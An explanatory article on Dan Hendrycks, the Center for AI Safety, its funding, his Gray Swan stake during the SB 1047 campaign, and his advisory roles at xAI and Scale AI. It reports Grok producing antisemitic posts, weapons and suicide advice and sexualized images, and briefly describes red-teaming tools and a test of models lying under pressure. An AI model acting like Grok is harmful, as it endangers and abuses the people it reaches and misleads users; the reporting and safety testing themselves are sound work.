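# Dan Hendrycks: his roles at the Center for AI Safety, xAI and Scale AI, and the conflict-of-interest questions

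## Who is Dan Hendrycks, and what does he run at the Center for AI Safety?

Dan Hendrycks is an American machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from artificial intelligence. While running it he also advised two AI companies and cofounded a third, and critics have asked whether those ties affected his judgment on AI policy. His posts, in order of date:

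- 2022 to now: cofounder and director of CAIS.
- From July 2023: safety adviser to xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models, for a dollar a year and no equity.
- 2024: gave up his equity in Gray Swan, an AI safety and security company that he had cofounded.
- From November 2024: adviser to Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests, again for a dollar.
- November 2026: said that he no longer advises AI companies.

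Engineers at those companies knew his work long before he advised any of them. In 2016, while still an undergraduate, Hendrycks proposed the Gaussian error linear unit, or GELU, with Kevin Gimpel. GELU is an activation function, a formula that a neural network applies to each number before passing it to the next layer. The usual activation function at the time turned every negative number into zero and left positive numbers unchanged. GELU multiplies each number by the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below it, so slightly negative numbers shrink without becoming zero and the function's graph has no sharp corner. Google's BERT and OpenAI's early GPT models used it.

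Hendrycks's other famous contribution is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test made up of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. He led the 2020 paper that introduced it. For several years developers quoted an MMLU score at nearly every model launch, until the models got too good for it. According to Time, Hendrycks credits his xAI post to his less well-known graduate research on safety. Much of that research was about how image classifiers fail on blurred, distorted or unfamiliar pictures.

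### What CAIS does

Hendrycks finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2022 and founded CAIS with Oliver Zhang the same year. The center does research, supports other people's research and campaigns for policy.

In *CAIS AI Safety Research*, an annotated list of papers, staff at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) say they pass over projects that make a model safer only by making it more capable in general. Developers already have good reason to pay for capability, so a charity adds little there. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 CAIS paper, applied the same idea to the field and argued that most benchmarks, including many presented as safety benchmarks, mainly track a model's general ability and the computing power used to train it.

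Much of the center's own output is benchmarks. WMDP uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. HarmBench standardizes attacks that try to make a model misbehave. The American and British AI safety institutes relied on it when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, according to the center's review of the year, *AISN #45* (2024). Some of the best-known tests measure plain capability, though. Humanity's Last Exam collects very hard expert questions, and the Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance jobs. CAIS defends such tests as a way for overseers to anticipate AI progress, but they also give developers a target, which is in slight tension with the rule about capabilities.

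People at Scale AI have helped write many of these. Alexandr Wang, then Scale AI's chief executive, and Hendrycks are the last two names on the WMDP paper of March 2024, eight months before Hendrycks became an adviser to the company. Both are also named on Humanity's Last Exam and on *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a national security paper they wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The advisory post therefore formalized an existing working partnership, which would not necessarily end with the post.

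The most useful thing CAIS offers outside researchers is probably free time on its computing cluster, since university groups often cannot afford to run large models. By the center's count, about 350 researchers had used the cluster by the end of 2024 and had produced 109 papers. The cluster has since shrunk from 256 Nvidia A100 chips, the figure in an earlier version of the center's *Compute Cluster* page, to 80, the figure the center gives as of November 2026. The earlier version also limited new outside applicants to people with grants from Schmidt Sciences, Eric Schmidt's philanthropy.

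The rest of the field-building is mostly teaching. Hendrycks wrote a textbook, which CAIS turned into an online course, and a second course followed on Coursera in 2026. *CAIS Field Building* also lists a seven-month fellowship for philosophers, $2,000 student scholarships and a $250,000 prize competition for new safety benchmarks. Schmidt Sciences paid for the competition.

CAIS lobbies through a separate organization, the CAIS Action Fund. American tax law lets an ordinary charity lobby only a little, so charities that want to do more often set up a sister organization under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. These organizations can lobby without that limit, but donations to them aren't tax-deductible. CAIS says the fund launched in 2024, but it already had two employees in December 2023, according to Intellispect's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Inc*, a profile drawn from tax filings.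 In 2024 the fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed it. The fund also campaigned in Washington for $10 million in funding for the US AI Safety Institute, and CAIS counts that campaign as a success.

In June 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced Kim's appointment to the new post of president, in charge of research and strategy. Kim was an early employee of xAI, where he led work on the tools and infrastructure behind the Grok models. Before that, he was an engineer at Scale AI. The second-ranking person at CAIS has therefore worked at both companies that Hendrycks, its director, advised. This may be a coincidence in a small industry, or Hendrycks may have met Kim through one of those companies. Either way, it matters for the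 remedies discussed below.

The same announcement created the Frontier Security Institute in Washington, led by Isaac Harris, who served 23 years in the Navy and later advised the Secretary of Defense on China and technology security. Its chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, once served as acting Secretary of Commerce. The institute is meant to help the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress understand, buy and govern advanced AI, which requires decent relations with the companies that sell it.

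### The Statement on AI Risk

CAIS is best known for the Statement on AI Risk, a 22-word sentence it published in May 2023. The statement reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't explain how AI might kill people, give a date or propose a policy.

Hendrycks wanted the statement to be short. He told The New York Times at the time that a long list of proposed interventions would have diluted the message, and that a short text could unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed a more specific open letter in March 2023, which asked AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months.

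Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed CAIS's one-sentence statement. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honored scientists in the field, along with Bill Gates, Congressman Ted Lieu and xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin. Time counted more than 500 signatures in September 2023, and the Center for AI Safety's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* now gives over 700. VentureBeat credited Musk with a key part in persuading AI leaders to sign. If that is right, Musk was helping a CAIS project before Hendrycks went to work for him.

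Critics noticed that company heads were near the top of the list of names. A company head who warns that AI could end the world also tells investors how powerful the product is and encourages lawmakers to worry about future systems instead of the ones on sale. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told VentureBeat that repeating such warnings was normalizing the belief that only threats to civilization matter. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University complained that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room."

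Hendrycks replied on Twitter that societies can manage several risks at once, and that ignoring present harms would be as reckless as attending only to them. The list of signatories is a better answer to the charge of marketing. Hinton had left Google that same month, and hundreds of the others were academics. Still, their sincerity is not evidence of Altman's motives. The statement's brevity brought the companies in, but it also meant that signing did not oblige OpenAI to do anything. The episode does show that CAIS owed part of its early fame to the cooperation of the companies it hoped to restrain.

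### Who pays for CAIS

In July 2023 VentureBeat reported that CAIS received over 90% of its funding via Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The funder's records make that figure plausible. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022 and links to three more: $4.03 million in 2023, $1.43 million for the philosophy fellowship and some research prizes, and $1.87 million in October 2023. The four grants total about $12.5 million. CAIS had revenue of $6.66 million in 2022, according to Cause IQ, so the first grant alone would cover 77% of that year's revenue.

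People still repeat the 90% figure, but it is out of date. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes the last payment as an "exit grant" worth about one year of operations. Open Philanthropy did not say there why it was leaving. It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving and now hosts its older reports under that name, including Berger's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025).

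CAIS did not shrink when that money ran down. Its 2024 revenue was $10.2 million, and no single funder supplied half or more of it, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile built on tax data. The claim about funders comes from a summary written by ChatGPT, so it deserves some caution, but Impala separately puts the largest grant of 2024 at a little over $1.9 million, less than a fifth of revenue. The two major funders in the summary are the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. Both mainly run donor-advised funds, which let private donors direct gifts that go out under the foundation's name, so outsiders cannot see whose money it was. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, is listed again among the grantors for 2025, so the exit may have been less final than it sounded.

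These donors also fund Hendrycks's salary. CAIS paid its executive director about $321,000 in 2024, according to Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*; the highest salary there the year before was $221,000. xAI and Scale AI pay him a dollar each, so the charity's donors contribute far more to his income.

In 2023, criticism of this money focused on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Many of its members rank extinction from AI among the gravest problems, and Moskovitz and Tuna are its most prominent donors. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and critic of the large AI labs, had argued in Wired that money from such billionaires shaped AI research priorities in ways that hurt marginalized people. Cho told VentureBeat that the movement was driving "the whole thing around AGI and existential risk." AGI, or artificial general intelligence,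 is a system about as able as a person across all kinds of tasks.

Hendrycks told The Boston Globe that he was never an adherent of effective altruism and that AI safety can stand apart from the movement. The first claim needs qualifying, because he has also said that he came to AI safety through 80,000 Hours, a career-advice program that effective altruists founded. By 2026 he was attacking ideas close to the movement's philosophical core. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he warned that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. The suspicion that he merely speaks for effective altruism is therefore much harder to hold now than in 2023. Gebru's point about money still holds, because it concerns which research gets funded, and a grantee can disagree with a funder's philosophy while working on the problem the funder chose.

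There is a further wrinkle. Moskovitz was also among the early investors in Anthropic, the company that CAIS publicly called unsafe in November 2026.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from a 2009 report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body. It defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment or action on a primary one. For the director of CAIS, the primary interest is its mission of reducing large-scale risks from AI. Secondary interests include money, loyalty to colleagues, access and reputation. Because a conflict is defined as a risk, a person can have one and still judge well, and pointing it out doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. The institute assesses how serious a conflict is by how likely the influence is and how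 much harm would follow from it.

Hendrycks's case involves more than one kind of conflict of interest, and people who argue about it often conflate them. His stake in Gray Swan was a financial conflict, because a rule that created demand for safety testing could have made his shares worth more. At xAI and Scale AI he had almost no money at issue, but he had competing roles, since an adviser owes a company candor and discretion while the head of a watchdog may need to criticize it in public. Dependence on donors is a third kind. It comes with nearly every nonprofit job, and it tends to influence the choice of subjects, before anyone reaches a conclusion.

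Disclosure is the easiest remedy and applies to all of these. Readers can then give less weight to what they hear, but they have to guess how much less, and the interest remains. Disclosure fails completely when a donor gives anonymously through a donor-advised fund.

Divestment works well against the conflict created by owning shares, because Hendrycks cannot profit from a company's future success through equity he no longer holds. He may still like his cofounders and want their company to do well, and selling his stake now cannot undo any influence it had on his earlier judgments. A one-dollar salary is similarly limited, because it removes the financial reward but he still holds the role.

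Recusal means stepping aside from a particular decision, as a committee member might do for one vote. It works poorly for the director of an AI safety organization because nearly all his work concerns AI companies. He could hand over single projects, such as a CAIS test that ranks Grok against its rivals, but the obvious person to take over would be CAIS's president, Kim, who helped build Grok.

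## Did his stake in Gray Swan conflict with his work for California's SB 1047?

In the first half of 2024, Hendrycks was campaigning for SB 1047, which would have made AI developers test their models and hire auditors. He also owned part of Gray Swan, a startup building tools to test AI models. He therefore had a conflict of interest until he gave up the shares that July. How serious it was depends on how much business the law would have brought Gray Swan.

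### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only very large models. Training a model had to take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in cloud computing. The bill also covered further-trained versions of these models if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely and write a safety plan. The plan had to set out how the developer would test for "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage; and disasters of similar size, including crimes that a model committed with little human oversight.

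Before releasing the model, the developer had to run a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model could help cause that kind of harm. The developer had to record the tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

The bill also required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting January 1, 2026, to check its compliance with these duties. The auditor would see unredacted documents, list any breaches and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer would then have to publish the report, with trade secrets and dangerous details blacked out, and the state attorney general could ask for the full text.

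The attorney general could also sue. If a breach caused death, injury or property damage, or put public safety in imminent danger, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat breach. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

These are the terms the legislature passed in August. The July version, which people were debating when the Gray Swan story broke, would also have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, and made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, dropped both provisions after complaints from industry but kept the audits.

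### What Hendrycks and the Action Fund did for it

*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists three outside groups as the bill's sponsors: the CAIS Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. In Sacramento, a sponsor helps a legislator prepare a bill and then lobbies for it. Nathan Calvin, the CAIS Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the fund gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions on what went into the bill.

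Hendrycks posted a long thread defending SB 1047's provisions, with a link to a page where supporters could write to their legislators, and on July 2 he testified for the bill before a judiciary committee. He also argued to the press that most companies were already doing safety tests under an executive order from President Biden, and that the bill would turn the order into law so that a later president couldn't cancel it (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). Another Fortune article, *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024), credited him with a big role in drafting the bill.

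The main events ran as follows:

- 2023: Wiener published an outline bill, SB 294, and approached CAIS and other groups for help in filling it out. CAIS set up the Action Fund, partly in response to such inquiries.
- February 7, 2024: Wiener introduced SB 1047.
- July 2: Hendrycks testified.
- July 16: Gray Swan launched publicly.
- July 19: the technology and politics outlet Pirate Wires accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest.
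- July 25: Gray Swan announced that he would give up his whole stake.
- August 28 and 29: the Assembly and then the Senate passed the bill.
- September 29: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Copies of the article that made the accusation have different dates. The newsletter copy of *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024) is dated June 19, while the copy on the Pirate Wires site (Pirate Wires, 2024) is dated July 19. July must be right, since the article mentions the testimony of July 2. July 19 was a Friday, so the launch "on Tuesday" was on July 16.

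### From the audits to the share price

Brandon Gorrell, who wrote the article, argued that the bill would create a market that Gray Swan was well placed to serve. An accounting firm such as PwC could do the audits, but it would need test data. That data could come from a tool like Gray Swan's Shade, which automatically attacks a model to find ways around its safeguards. Developers who had to write a safety plan would want such a tool, so Gray Swan would earn more and Hendrycks's shares would rise in value.

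The text of the bill supports a stronger version of this argument than the one Gorrell made. The bill required developers themselves to test, regardless of what auditors did. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could also compare its safety plan with those of its rivals, so once one large developer had bought a good testing tool, the others would have had a legal reason to buy one too. The tool would have looked cheap next to a possible $10 million fine. Pirate Wires found that Gray Swan already had a British government contract, worth about £129,000, that included measuring what AI could do in offensive hacking, one of the dangers the bill addressed.

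Gorrell also suggested that Gray Swan could set the standards for the whole industry and control how they were enforced. This is much less convincing, because the bill left the rules for auditors to a state agency, under a board whose members could not have a financial interest in any company the board regulated. Pirate Wires also corrected its claim that the Frontier Model Division would choose the auditors.

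Hendrycks had begun to answer the suspicion on July 17, two days before the article came out. He wrote on X that the audits were closer to the PwC kind, which check whether a company did what it said it would do, than to audits of whether its testing was good enough. He added that Gray Swan had no plan to offer them. The bill mostly supports his description, because it called for an audit of compliance. The distinction is less clear than he suggested, though, because compliance included taking reasonable care over testing, which is hard to audit without judging whether the tests were any good.

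Gray Swan (2024) was firmer, saying in its statement of July 25, "We are not and will not be an AI compliance auditing company." It added that it took no position on the bill and that its products would not be designed to meet the audit requirements. Even if all of that is true, the problem of the tools remains, because a company can sell test software to a developer without auditing anyone. The statement's claim that Gray Swan's business model was independent of the bill is more relevant.

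Events since then have mostly confirmed that claim. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Gray Swan did well without it. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) announced in May 2026 that the company had raised $40 million and had more than 20 customers. Eleven recent system cards, which are developers' reports on how they tested a model, cited its work. They included cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which were paying for tests that no California law required.

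The same announcement also partly supports the critics. Gray Swan's best-known customers are the kind of developer SB 1047 targeted, and they use its tests before release, when the bill would have required testing. The announcement also cites tightening regulation as one reason unsecured AI is becoming more expensive to deploy. So the company didn't need the bill, but it would probably have gained something from it.

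It is hard to say how much Gray Swan would have gained from the bill. If Hendrycks was right that most large developers were already testing, the bill would have added little new demand at first. It would mainly have kept the existing demand in place after Donald Trump canceled Biden's order in January 2025. Hendrycks publicly argued for the bill on the basis of that permanence, which is also what a shareholder in a testing company would have liked best. However, few developers spend $100 million on training one model, and Gray Swan aimed to sell to AI developers of every size.

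There is little sign that the shares shaped his advice. Senator Scott Wiener's 2023 outline already required AI labs to test their most advanced models rigorously, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Calvin says Wiener published the outline before asking the sponsors for help, so this requirement, the bill's central one, probably did not come from anyone at CAIS. Hendrycks had also been warning about AI disasters for years, and he would almost certainly have supported a bill like this one even if he had owned no shares.

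However, he handled disclosure badly. When he testified on July 2, Gray Swan had not yet launched, so legislators had little chance of knowing about his stake unless he told them. He then described himself on X as an adviser to the company, while its website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". This looks more like carelessness than a scheme, since someone hiding a scheme would probably not have put his name on a public launch during the fight over the bill. But he should have told legislators about his shares before he testified.

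### What he gave up

Gray Swan said that Hendrycks had decided to divest "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. The statement did not include the value of his stake.

The often-repeated figure of $20 million for Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan is wrong. It comes from Scott Alexander, who supported SB 1047 and wrote a history of the campaign on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, after the veto. Alexander wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity after "trolls" accused him of a conflict. When readers objected, Alexander added a footnote saying that the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount". The $20 million was equity in xAI that Hendrycks says he was offered and turned down, so the figure is based on his own account.

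Hendrycks's actual sacrifice was smaller when he gave up his Gray Swan shares, though it has probably grown. The shares were risky because the startup had launched only nine days earlier. After a $40 million funding round, they would very likely be worth much more, depending on the size of his holding and how much new investors would have diluted it.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten complained that Hendrycks divested only after being "caught with his hand in the cookie jar." The commenter is right about the timing: Hendrycks sold under pressure, six days after the article, and could have sold before he testified. But he could also have kept the shares and left the campaign to the Action Fund's staff. His decision to sell and stay in the campaign is decent evidence that the campaign mattered more to him than the shares.

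His opponents had money at stake too. Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li wrote an article against the bill that influenced members of Congress. Alexander quoted a complaint that neither the article nor the politicians citing it mentioned her billion-dollar AI startup, which was backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led much of the opposition. This makes the critics' outrage look selective, but it doesn't excuse Hendrycks, who was running a public-interest charity and should meet a higher standard than an investor.

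Because he divested, Hendrycks had no financial interest in Gray Swan during the last two months of the campaign, which included the votes in both houses. But he remained an adviser. Gray Swan said it looked forward to "his continued contributions to our products and services", so he was still helping to improve tools that a testing law would have made more useful. Someone who works on a company's tools can come to believe that regulators should require its way of testing, whether or not he owns shares. Leaving the post would have cost him no money and would have removed most of the doubt about his impartiality.

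Hendrycks's tie to Gray Swan also became more awkward as the company grew, because its customers now include several of the companies whose safety CAIS publicly judges. The tie may have ended since. The May 2026 announcement lists Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson as cofounders and does not mention Hendrycks. In November 2026 he said he no longer advises AI companies, which presumably includes Gray Swan.

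### Musk and the bill

Reporters noticed Hendrycks's tie to Elon Musk before his stake in Gray Swan. On June 5, 2024, Quach (2024) reported in Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* that people connected to Musk were backing the bill. The article cited Hendrycks's role as safety adviser to Musk's xAI and the millions of dollars Musk had given the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill.

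This is thin evidence that Musk was behind the bill. Quach wrote that the backers were motivated by fear that Trump would undo Biden's order if he won the election. At the time, Musk was discussing an advisory role with Trump. A spokesman for Musk would have been unlikely to tell Semafor, as Hendrycks did on behalf of CAIS, that it might make sense not to ally with Trump if he took a strong stance against AI safety.

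Musk endorsed the bill only on August 26, in the last week of the session. He called the decision "a tough call" and said California should probably pass the bill. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, noted that the law would probably affect Musk as well, since xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. The bill applied to any company doing business in California, so xAI could not have avoided it by building in Tennessee.

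Some of Alexander's readers suspected that Musk wanted to slow down his competitors. That is possible, because a company that is behind can gain from a rule that delays everyone. But the bill would have subjected xAI to the same audits and fines once it trained a large enough model, and OpenAI, Google and Meta, which could supposedly afford such rules most easily, all opposed it. Musk had also been calling for AI regulation for years.

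Alexander guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for the endorsement. If so, Hendrycks influenced xAI in this case, while critics of such roles usually worry about the reverse. But this is only a guess, and one endorsement is weak evidence of what happened inside xAI.

### The audits in SB 53

In his veto, Newsom objected to the bill's design, saying it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. In 2025, Wiener proposed SB 53, a narrower bill that mainly required developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The CAIS Action Fund did not sponsor it.

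SB 53 also included an audit requirement for a while. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed annual third-party audits of whether developers were following their own safety plans. The audits would have begun only in 2030, to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow and meet the demand. The requirement was gone by September, and the committee listed its removal first among the changes made to satisfy opponents. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. Large developers now have to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they don't have to hire any.

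The July analysis supports the first step of the critics' argument, because legislative staff also expected an audit duty to create business for auditors. The rest of the argument looks weaker now, because California has never imposed the duty that critics expected to enrich Gray Swan, and the company found customers without it. This suggests that Hendrycks had less to gain from the bill than Pirate Wires supposed, though he may still have had a conflict in July 2024, when neither he nor the legislators could know the outcome.

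In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, under which a state agency will approve independent organizations to assess the risks of AI systems, with criteria due by January 2028. Hendrycks no longer owns shares in Gray Swan, so he won't profit from them if the law creates a market for testing tools.

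## What did he do for xAI and Scale AI, and did it compromise his independence?

Hendrycks advised xAI on safety and worked with Scale AI on research, both for almost no pay. These roles didn't stop him from supporting SB 1047, which would have bound xAI. His critics' best case is that in July 2025 he vouched for xAI's safety testing when nobody outside the company could see the results.

| Company | Start | Role | Pay | Shares |
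|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | July 2023 | Safety adviser | $1 a year | None |
| Scale AI | November 2024 | Adviser, after a year of joint research and model testing | $12 a year | None |
| Meta AI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The figure of $12 a year for Scale AI comes from Hendrycks, who told Goldman that the job "pays me 12x my xAI role". Some biographies list it as $1, perhaps because $12 a year is $1 a month.

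### How he joined xAI

In 2021, while still a doctoral student, Hendrycks predicted on an online forum that Musk would go back to building advanced AI in 2023. When reports of a new Musk company appeared that year, the CAIS newsletter, which Hendrycks edits, warned that the company would probably increase competition between AI developers and leave them less time for safety. Hendrycks emailed Igor Babuschkin at xAI to ask how it planned to handle safety, and according to Time, his recruitment grew out of that email. He didn't meet Musk until late in the interviews. On July 12, Fortune (2023) reported that xAI's new website listed him as an adviser.

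Hendrycks told Time that the newsletter's warning still stood and that competitive pressure was the largest risk factor. He said he had raised it when he first met Musk, and that Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race." He expected Musk's money to make xAI a leading developer whether or not Hendrycks was involved, so he preferred to advise it on safety.

This is a reasonable argument if the advice changes what the company does, but public descriptions of the job give very few details of his duties. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor's profile on the website of a Singapore government conference on AI, describes the post as one he holds "independently", which presumably means he was an outside consultant. It is unclear how many hours he worked, whether he saw models before release, or whether anyone at xAI had to act on his advice.

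### What a token salary leaves in place

Hendrycks had no shares in xAI, so he would not get richer if it overtook its rivals. If he turned down about $20 million in xAI equity, as he says, that was a real sacrifice. Other conflicts of interest remain. An adviser can talk to the people who run the company and may see unreleased work, and he could lose that access by criticizing them in public. He also gets to know them, and most people find it harder to criticize colleagues than strangers. Finally, Hendrycks had a reason to think well of xAI's safety work, because a safety disaster there would make his decision to join look foolish.

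xAI, for its part, got to use his name. The headline of the VentureBeat report on his appointment called xAI "the 4th top research lab focused on AI apocalypse", before the company had released anything. The Singapore conference billed him as "AI Safety Advisor, xAI, US" and mentioned CAIS only in the biography underneath. The token salary probably made his name more valuable to xAI, because an adviser who takes no money looks disinterested.

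Some people in AI safety worried about this from the start. In a 2023 online discussion, one critic feared that Hendrycks would give xAI a tacit endorsement from the whole field, which could be very harmful. The critic, who praised the Statement on AI Risk, thought that the name "Center for AI Safety" already made a young organization sound as if it spoke for everyone, and that Hendrycks was using a reputation other researchers had built. Hendrycks argued in the discussion that xAI would probably have had no safety advising by default. The critic didn't think this was enough, because the advice might make the company look safer without changing its direction.

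The critic was right that people would read the appointment as an endorsement. When someone in another discussion asked why xAI should count as a safety-conscious company, one answer was that Hendrycks advised it.

There is also weak evidence that his advisory role affected what CAIS published. After xAI launched with Hendrycks as an adviser, the CAIS newsletter called the company's effect on AI risk unclear. It repeated the point about competition but weighed it against Musk's long record of worrying about AI safety. This is milder than the earlier warning, though CAIS may simply have learned more about the company in between.

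Readers of that newsletter could at least judge for themselves, because it mentioned his post and token salary in the same passage. Hendrycks was much more open about these jobs than he had been about Gray Swan. CAIS's press page links to news reports of both appointments, by Peters and Roth (2023), *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*, and by Goldman. He also talked about xAI on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Dan Hendrycks on Catastrophic AI Risks*.

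### Grok 4

xAI released its Grok 4 model on July 9, 2025, without a system card. Grok had just caused a scandal on X by calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting antisemitic abuse, so safety researchers were already paying attention.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, publicly complained that xAI had released no information about any safety testing or dangerous-capability evaluations. He said Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic also publicly criticized the Grok launch, calling it "reckless" and saying it broke with the practice of other major labs, as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*.

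Barak and Marks both worked for xAI's rivals, as Barak admitted in his first sentence. This doesn't weaken their main complaint much, because anyone could check that xAI had not published a system card. Marks also conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases. But he said that those companies "at least do something, anything" to assess safety before release and that xAI did not. He was in no position to verify that claim about xAI, because it concerned the company's private work.

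Hendrycks replied on X that it was "false" to say xAI had done no dangerous-capability evaluations. He was probably right, and it is normal for an adviser to correct a factual error about a company. However, xAI had not published the results, so readers had to take his word for it. TechCrunch concluded that outsiders didn't really know what xAI had done to test the model.

If Hendrycks had held no post at xAI, the obvious response to its releasing a frontier model without a system card would have been to say that it should publish one. Al-Sibai reports only his denial. He may have pressed xAI for a card in private, and an adviser bound by confidentiality couldn't easily have released the results himself. But a well-known safety advocate had defended the company while its evidence was still secret, which went further than the tacit endorsement the critic had feared in 2023.

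xAI published a model card for Grok 4 about six weeks later, in August 2025, along with a risk management framework. The card included scores on WMDP, the CAIS test of dangerous knowledge, which supports Hendrycks's claim that xAI tested for dangerous capabilities, although a card from August can't prove what the company had done by July 9. The framework also relied on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, which CAIS and Scale AI built together. It is unclear whether Hendrycks wrote any of the framework, but xAI was at least using his center's research. The standard it set was low, since a model could pass by lying in just under half of the MASK cases.

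xAI's later safety record was poor. In 2026, several AI safety nonprofits and two former OpenAI employees, Steven Adler (who left in 2024) and Page Hedley (who left in 2019), wrote to investors in SpaceX, which had bought xAI and was preparing to go public. They warned that xAI's safety problems could lead to lawsuits and regulation. Their examples included Grok bringing up "white genocide" unprompted and generating thousands of sexualized images of women and children, after which at least 37 state attorneys general demanded that xAI protect people better. Hedley told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices "nearly across the board" among leading developers.

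The letter credited xAI with expanding an agreement with the White House that allowed tests of its models before release, and said the company's history had not "foreclosed a better future". But it also cited a Washington Post report that xAI had only "two or three" people working on safety as of January. Hendrycks had by then been the company's safety adviser for two and a half years. An outside adviser can't hire people, so the shortage isn't his fault, but it suggests that Musk was not giving safety much priority, despite what he had said about the extinction race.

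Encode AI, which had sponsored SB 1047 together with the CAIS Action Fund, was one of the groups that signed the letter. WIRED does not name CAIS among the signers. It would have been awkward for CAIS to sign a letter attacking a company that its director advised. Competing roles usually cause harm through silence, because outsiders can't tell whether the adviser's organization would otherwise have spoken up.

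### Joint work with Scale AI

When Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI, he said he had already worked with the company for a year on research and on tests of models' safety and capabilities. Goldman pointed out that Scale might gain an adviser with connections across the AI industry who was also close to Musk, just as Musk was joining the Trump administration. She recalled the dispute over Gray Swan but quoted nobody who objected to the Scale role.

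The best-known product of the collaboration is Humanity's Last Exam. CAIS and Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes for questions at the limit of expert knowledge. They tested each submission on several leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models did badly. The finished exam has about 2,500 questions. Hendrycks told The New York Times that a conversation with Musk had prompted the project, because Musk thought the questions in MMLU were only at undergraduate level.

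Scale had a commercial interest in the exam. It sells training data, increasingly written by experts, and a famous test that the best models failed was good advertising for that data. CAIS and Scale also kept some questions private to detect models that had memorized the public ones, so Scale helped hold the secret questions used to test its own customers' models. There is no sign that Scale misused them, but a partner that didn't sell to the developers being tested would have been a safer choice.

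xAI had an interest in it too. When it launched Grok 4, it promoted the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, so its safety adviser's test was helping to sell a model that had no system card. Hendrycks could hardly have tilted the result, since the questions have fixed answers and every developer could report a score. The effect on his research agenda is a more plausible worry. After Musk's complaint, CAIS built a harder test of capability despite its rule about such work, though it may well have done so anyway.

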